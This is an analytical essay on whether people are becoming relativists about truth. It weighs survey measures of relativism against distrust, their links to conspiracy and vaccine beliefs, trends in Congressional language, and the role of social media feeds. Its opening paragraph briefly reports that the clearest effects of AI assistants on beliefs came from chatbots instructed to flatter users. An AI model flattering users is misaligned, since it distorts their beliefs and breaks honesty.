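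AI assistants are more likely to divide people who ask for personal advice, use an assistant that remembers them for months, or pick one that shares their politics. Most of the evidence so far concerns what the models write, and the clearest effects on beliefs come from chatbots that researchers had instructed to flatter users. The risk could grow if companies personalise their assistants more heavily or if people with different views start to use different assistants.

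Even when an assistant brings Ann's beliefs about a vaccine closer to Ben's, her trust in scientists may not change. She may credit the assistant rather than the researchers whose work it summarised.

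## Whether people are becoming relativists about truth

Most conspiracy believers seem to think that there is one truth and that somebody is hiding it. Psychologists have also tried to measure relativism more directly, by asking people how far they agree with statements about the nature of truth. People who agree with these statements tend to hold more false beliefs. But many of the statements measure something other than relativism, and very little of the research deals with change over time or with feeds.

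### The statements people respond to

In *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, Garrett and Weeks (2017) wrote twelve statements to measure three attitudes, with four statements for each. "I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not" measures faith in intuition. "A hunch needs to be confirmed with data" measures the need for evidence. Statements such as "Facts are dictated by those in power" and "Scientific conclusions are shaped by politics" measure the attitude they called "truth is political".

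Faith in intuition and the need for evidence are attitudes about how to judge what is true, and neither is a form of relativism. A person who relies on their gut to tell true claims from false ones assumes that some claims really are false.

Julia Aspernäs and two colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden came closer to the philosophers' definitions in 2023, because they measured subjectivism and cultural relativism separately. According to an article on the website of the retailer Galaxus, their statements for subjectivism include "If something feels right, then it is true" and "There is no truth, only opinions", and one for cultural relativism is "A statement can be true in one culture and not in another". Someone could agree with the last statement without being a relativist about truth, since it holds for ordinary statements about table manners.

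Julius März, Ann-Kathrin Arui and Bastiaan Rutjens published the "Youniversalism" scale in 2026. According to the University of Amsterdam, where Rutjens works, it has two parts. The part on "experiential" truth is close to Garrett and Weeks's measure of faith in intuition, and one of its statements is almost the same as one of theirs. The part on "subjective" truth includes "The truth comes from within", which sounds like subjectivism, and "What is true depends on the context", which may not be subjectivist. For example, everyone can agree that "This dose is safe" is true of an adult and false of a baby.

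Avendaño, Holford and colleagues (2026), in *That's not my truth!*, also distinguished epistemic subjectivism, the view that truth is personal, from sociopolitical constructivism, the view that truth is a product of society and power. The second resembles "truth is political".

In *We can't trust them!*, the communication researcher Michael Hameleers (2026) measured what he calls factual relativism by averaging responses to seven statements into a single score. One statement is "The truth is in the eye of the beholder". Another is "It is hard to tell which sources of information can be trusted", but that is about sources, so a firm believer in objective truth could agree with it.

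### Relativism or distrust

Clara, Elena and David show how much the wording matters. Clara refuses a vaccine because she trusts studies that contradict the official ones, and Elena thinks every source lies. Only David is a relativist, because he thinks the vaccine is harmful for him and safe for other people. The table gives the answers they would probably choose.

| Statement | Clara | Elena | David |
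|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are dictated by those in power | Agree | Agree | Either |
| Scientific conclusions are shaped by politics | Agree | Agree | Either |
| It is hard to tell which sources of information can be trusted | Disagree | Agree | Either |
| I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| If something feels right, then it is true | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

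Clara and Elena would both score high on "truth is political", although both think there is one truth about the vaccine. David could score high or low, because he has no particular view about power. A high score is therefore better evidence of distrust than of relativism. Garrett and Weeks intended the scale to capture the idea that truth is relative, and some people who score high may believe this, but we can't tell how many from the scores alone.

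The statement about scientific conclusions can also describe events fairly. After the CDC lost its vaccine experts, supporters of either party could reasonably have said that politics was shaping its conclusions.

Studies of what populists write and say support the distrust reading. In his chapter of a 2024 book on post-truth populism, Venizelos cites research by Tuukka Ylä-Anttila, who found that populists did not take a relativist position towards truth but relied on "data" and "facts" to prove their point. Venizelos also cites Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer, who found that right-wing populists and conspiracy theorists accept scientific ways of knowing but regard organised science as corrupt and want other authorities in its place. He adds that left-wing populists often supported scientific guidance during the pandemic. Venizelos criticises the whole idea of post-truth populism, so he may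 have chosen examples that suit his case.

In *It's Our Epistemic Environment, not Our Attitude Toward Truth, that Matters*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2023) blames false beliefs mostly on misleading surroundings and thinks the public still cares about truth. He also thinks many survey answers are insincere. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of Trump's crowd and Barack Obama's visibly larger one, and asked which was bigger. Trump voters were more likely than Clinton voters to choose Trump's. This was especially true of better-educated Republicans, who had presumably recognised the photographs and were showing which side they were on.

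Answers to "Facts are dictated by those in power" could also depend on who is in office. Garrett and Weeks collected their 2016 answers while a Democrat was president, and conservatives agreed with the "truth is political" statements somewhat more than liberals did (correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 in two surveys). If people were mainly expressing distrust of whoever was in office, Democrats should agree more under a Republican president, just as their trust in the CDC fell after 2025, whereas a change of president should make little difference if people were expressing a philosophical view.

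### Links with false beliefs

Whatever the statements measure, people's answers to them predict belief in conspiracy theories. Garrett and Weeks asked 630 Americans about seven such theories in October 2016. Religious fundamentalism, political identity and education together accounted for 22% of the variation in how strongly people believed them. Adding the three attitudes raised this to 42%. People with more faith in intuition, or who agreed more that "truth is political", tended to believe the theories more, while those with a greater need for evidence tended to believe them less.

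Part of that increase follows almost by definition. One of the theories was that government agencies such as the CIA and FBI killed Martin Luther King. Anyone who believes that already thinks powerful people dictate the official facts, so they will probably agree with the statement to that effect. Participants also answered the questions about conspiracy theories first, and some may have chosen answers about truth to fit the theories they had just endorsed.

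Beliefs about vaccines and the climate had weaker links with the three attitudes. In a separate survey of 625 people, Garrett and Weeks found that the attitudes explained a further 6 percentage points of the variation in beliefs about whether vaccines cause autism, and a further 3 points for human influence on the climate. People who scored one standard deviation higher on "truth is political" were about 0.17 standard deviations less accurate about vaccines. Faith in intuition had no significant link with either belief. The links on these two topics did not depend on whether people were liberal or conservative, which counts against the idea that the attitudes are only a way of expressing party loyalty.

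*Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* (Rudloff, Hutmacher and Appel, 2023) used the same statements to study behaviour. It surveyed 1,268 Americans in July 2022, when nearly everyone who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine had received one. Being vaccinated had a correlation of −0.27 with the belief that "truth is political" and 0.25 with the need for evidence. The figures imply that unvaccinated people averaged about 4.1 on the seven-point "truth is political" scale and vaccinated people about 3.1. The midpoint is 4, so the average unvaccinated person neither agreed nor disagreed that truth is political.

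Rudloff and colleagues group strong faith in intuition, a low need for evidence and the belief that "truth is political" together as "post-truth epistemic beliefs". But the correlation between faith in intuition and the belief that truth is political was only 0.23 in their sample, so many people who trust their intuition don't think that those in power decide the facts, and many who do think so don't trust their intuition. A combined score could rise because of either attitude, and neither is necessarily relativism.

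The Swedish research has the best measure of relativism. According to Linköping University, Aspernäs and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Swedes and then more than 400 people in Britain. Those who thought truth was subjective were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, to find deep meaning in nonsense sentences, and to keep their beliefs when the facts contradicted them. These links held after the researchers controlled for analytical ability and political orientation. The results were weaker and partly contradictory for cultural relativism, the view that truth differs from group to group, which is the kind of relativism the argument about feeds predicts.

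To the researchers' surprise, subjectivists in the British sample were also more dogmatic. A consistent subjectivist should accept that other people have truths of their own. One explanation is that "it's true for me" protects a belief from criticism, since no outside fact can count against it. Another is that people who agree that whatever feels right is true mean that their own feelings are reliable. They would then believe in one truth and be very confident in themselves, which would explain their dogmatism. Acquiescence bias could also have raised scores on subjectivism, dogmatism and conspiracy belief together.

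A later study makes it less likely that acquiescence explains all of the results. *The role of truth relativist and realist views in bullshit receptivity* (Aspernäs, Nilsson and Erlandsson, 2025) measured both relativism and truth realism, the view that truth does not depend on what people think. Relativists were more likely to pass on misinformation about science and less likely to pass on accurate information, while realists were less likely to pass on misinformation. People who agree with everything would score high on both scales, so if acquiescence were the whole explanation, the two scores should not have opposite relationships with sharing misinformation.

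These results still don't show why relativists share what they do. Suppose other people share six of ten accurate posts and two of ten false ones. Relativists who see no difference between true and false might share four of each, while relativists who distrust official science might share three accurate posts and five false ones. Both groups would share more misinformation and less accurate information than other people, so the correlations would have the same signs. Critics of post-truth politics fear the first group's indifference to truth. The second group's preference for unofficial sources is closer to Clara's position.

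Avendaño and colleagues studied politics rather than science. In their representative sample of 1,000 Americans, people with more relativist beliefs supported democracy less and trusted election results less. The researchers also found two groups with a highly politicised conception of truth, one of Democrats (17% of the whole sample) and one of Republicans (16.5%). Both groups were more willing to support breaches of democratic norms and political violence against the other party. The two groups resembled each other in many ways and differed from the rest of their own parties.

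A third of Americans holding such views would be a large number, but seeing truth as politicised doesn't necessarily make someone a relativist. Someone who thinks the other party's truth is as good as their own has little reason to support violence against that party. Like the subjectivists' dogmatism, support for violence is easier to understand if people in these groups believe that their opponents control what counts as true and are wrong.

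The groups are similar in size, which suggests that this is not peculiar to the right. Aspernäs and colleagues found that people on the right were more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to share science misinformation. But in an article about her doctoral thesis from Linköping University (2025), Aspernäs warns against singling out political groups and calls the correlations with right-leaning politics "not very strong".

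People's view of truth is also linked to their trust in science. People who described themselves as more spiritual scored higher on the Youniversalism scale and trusted science less. Rutjens suggests that doctors and science communicators might reach such people better through stories and personal experiences than through dry facts. Stories may well persuade them, but stories about vaccine injuries would persuade them in the same way.

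### Attempts to change views of truth

None of these correlations shows that relativism causes false beliefs. False beliefs could instead lead to relativism, because a person whose beliefs experts keep contradicting may say "well, that's my truth" to end the argument. Garrett and Weeks measured attitudes to truth in September 2016 and beliefs about vaccines in November, but that order does little to show which caused which, since their model did not include people's earlier beliefs about vaccines.

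An experiment could settle whether relativism about truth leads people to believe or share more misinformation by making some people more relativist and measuring the effect. Aspernäs, Nilsson and Erlandsson tried this but largely failed to make people more relativist. If beliefs don't change, the experiment can't show how a change would affect people's response to misinformation. The failure suggests that a short intervention seldom alters people's view of truth, but it can't rule out an effect of years of exposure.

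Hameleers tested the effect of accusations that elites are lying, a cause closer to what people see online. For the chapter *The Epistemic Dimension of Populist Communication* (Hameleers, 2024), he first analysed 100 articles published on the right-wing American news site Breitbart in the year to June 2023. The articles used opinion polls and the anger of ordinary people as evidence, and called the claims of Democrats and mainstream media lies. He then showed 169 Americans either a neutral report on immigration policy or one that accused the media and elites of deceiving the people. Those who read the accusation scored 4.53 on a seven-point scale of factual relativism and the others scored 4.41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

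In his 2026 experiment, 428 participants each read one article on immigration and one on climate change, in versions that blamed politicians, the media or nobody. One version said that the press "deliberately misleads the ordinary people for profit". The accusations again had no direct effect on factual relativism, but they raised it among people who already distrusted the media, compared with similar people who read the neutral articles. However, some of the seven statements describe distrust, so this group may have become more distrustful without becoming more relativist.

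Accusations of lying are also an odd way to turn people into relativists, because they imply that there is a truth to hide. Hameleers recognised that such messages could strengthen the belief that there is one truth, but he expected the general public to react differently. His results give little support for that expectation.

But both experiments were too small to detect effects of the size that changes to feeds usually have. With about 85 people in each group, the 2024 experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. If its three groups were equal in size, the 2026 experiment had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.29. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced affective polarisation by 0.027. A single article is also much less exposure than a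 daily feed.

### Whether relativism is growing

No survey series seems to have put the same statements about truth to comparable samples year after year, as Pew has done with confidence in scientists. Rutjens says that the way people determine what is true is changing. However, the scale meant to measure this change dates from 2026, so there are no earlier scores to compare.

The nearest thing to a series comes from Garrett and Weeks's statements, which different researchers used in 2016 and 2022. They offered five, nine and seven possible answers in different surveys, so the averages have to go on a common scale first:

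score out of 100 = (average − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100

On this scale, 50 is the midpoint between strongly disagreeing and strongly agreeing.

| Attitude | August 2016 | October 2016 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is political | 51 | 44 | 39 |
| Need for evidence | 69 | 61 | 79 |
| Faith in intuition | 57 | 57 | 61 |

These figures show neither a rise nor a decline in the belief that truth is political. The two 2016 surveys took place about two months apart but differ by 7 points, probably because they offered different numbers of answer options and the October survey left out one of the twelve statements by mistake. Other researchers ran the 2022 survey, so a gap of a few points between it and the earlier ones may have nothing to do with public opinion. Researchers could start a proper series cheaply by repeating one of these surveys with the same answer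 options.

Individuals do change their answers. When Garrett and Weeks questioned the same people in August and November 2016, the correlation between their two "truth is political" scores was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place in the ranking. Much of the change is measurement error, since four statements measure an attitude only roughly. If the scale's reliability is about 0.78, which is typical of their surveys, correcting for this error gives a correlation of 0.56 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.72. That leaves some real change within three months, but the correlation doesn't show the national trend.

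The longest record covers politicians rather than the public. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches*, examined 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. Their software learned from the speeches which words occur in similar surroundings, and represented each word as a list of numbers. The researchers then compared each speech with 49 words typical of evidence, such as "fact" and "proof", and 35 typical of intuition, such as "guess" and "believe":

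score = similarity to the evidence words − similarity to the intuition words

A speech with a similarity of 0.6 to the evidence words and 0.5 to the intuition words would score 0.1. The average score was fairly stable until the 1940s, rose to a peak in 1975–76, and has since fallen to its lowest level on record. Both parties followed the same path for most of that time, but Republicans' scores fell more steeply in 2021–22.

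This decline was under way nearly 30 years before Facebook existed, so personalised feeds can't have started it. A straight line from the mid-1970s accounts for 93% of the variation since then, which makes a sharp turn when feeds arrived unlikely. Aroyehun and colleagues point to other possible causes, including growing polarisation and live television coverage, which reached the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986 and gave members an audience to perform for. In their models, polarisation helped to predict later language, but not the reverse.

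People can also shift towards intuitive language without becoming relativists. A senator who says "I believe this bill will save lives" is expressing a conviction about what will happen, whatever other people believe. The shift may still matter, because members of Congress who argue from conviction give their opponents less to check.

### The link with feeds

The closest study of social media is *Effects of epistemic beliefs, science populism, and social media use* (Wang and Akin, 2025), a national survey of 1,405 American adults. It covered epistemic beliefs, populist attitudes to science, use of mainstream and alternative social media, and false beliefs about climate change. Neither kind of social media use had a direct effect on the false beliefs, but the links between people's attitudes and their false beliefs varied with how much they used social media.

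Such a pattern can arise if social media affects different people's beliefs in opposite ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy users believe one more false claim than light users among people who trust their gut, and one fewer among people who want evidence. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero. Wang and Akin conclude that social media's harm to beliefs about climate change may have been overstated. But their survey treats attitudes to truth as a cause, not an outcome, so it can't show whether social media makes anyone a relativist. It also measured platform use, not what the ranking systems showed people.

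Garrett and Weeks's 2016 survey provides a little evidence on that question. People who made more use of conservative political websites agreed slightly more that truth is political (a correlation of 0.08), and those who made more use of liberal ones agreed slightly less (−0.08). Each correlation accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. These are also websites that readers choose to visit, not personalised feeds.

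Feeds could still influence people who trust their gut without changing their view of truth. Rudloff and colleagues suggest that people's intuitions about COVID-19 vaccines depended on the media they followed. Suppose Ann and Ben both trust their gut. Ann's feed has shown her months of frightening stories about side effects, and Ben's has shown him nurses giving routine jabs. The vaccine feels dangerous to Ann and safe to Ben, so each thinks the other is wrong, even though they share the same standard for what is true.

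Hameleers and van der Meer (2025) make the best-developed argument for a wider connection in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*. They argue that misinformation and accusations against the media, science and the courts weaken the institutions that establish facts. People then judge claims by their political side, and the two sides come to hold directly opposed factual beliefs, which may harm democracy in the long run. As an example, they cite Meta's decision in early 2025 to stop supporting fact-checkers, which they think further cements "the relative status of facts".

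This argument treats two changes as one. The first is polarisation, in which two sides hold opposed factual beliefs and each may be certain that it is right. Hannon's point that most voters find their own views obviously correct applies here. The second is "the relative status of facts", which could mean that people have become relativists, though Hameleers's own experiments offer little evidence of that. It could also mean that facts no longer settle public disputes because no referee has the trust of both sides. This version of the argument is more plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be a relativist. Meta's decision removed one such referee but did not promote the idea that truth is personal.

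People's views of truth might also shape their feeds. Suppose a platform offers Ann and David two videos, one of a doctor explaining a trial and one of a woman describing how she felt after a jab. If David watches the personal story to the end and Ann prefers the doctor's video, engagement ranking will send him more personal stories. A survey would then find that people who trust feelings see more such videos, even if the videos had changed nobody's mind. Lewandowsky and colleagues have proposed a model that also starts with beliefs. In it, "epistemic drift" combines with emotions to make people share low-quality information, and makes online discussion of science more toxic.

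Nobody appears to have tested whether relativists choose different feeds, but there is a related result about distrust. In the 2026 experiment by Hameleers, people who already distrusted the media became less interested in reading more from established sources after reading that the media were deceiving the public. On a real platform, the ranking system would learn from that choice and show them fewer such sources. Distrust and the feed could then reinforce each other.

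To separate the two directions, researchers could measure people's views of truth before they join a platform and again a year later, and compare them with similar people who did not join. A study of existing users alone might miss effects that happened years earlier, a problem that also weakened the 2020 experiments on Facebook. Researchers would also have to allow for how much people's answers vary within a few months when their feeds have not changed.
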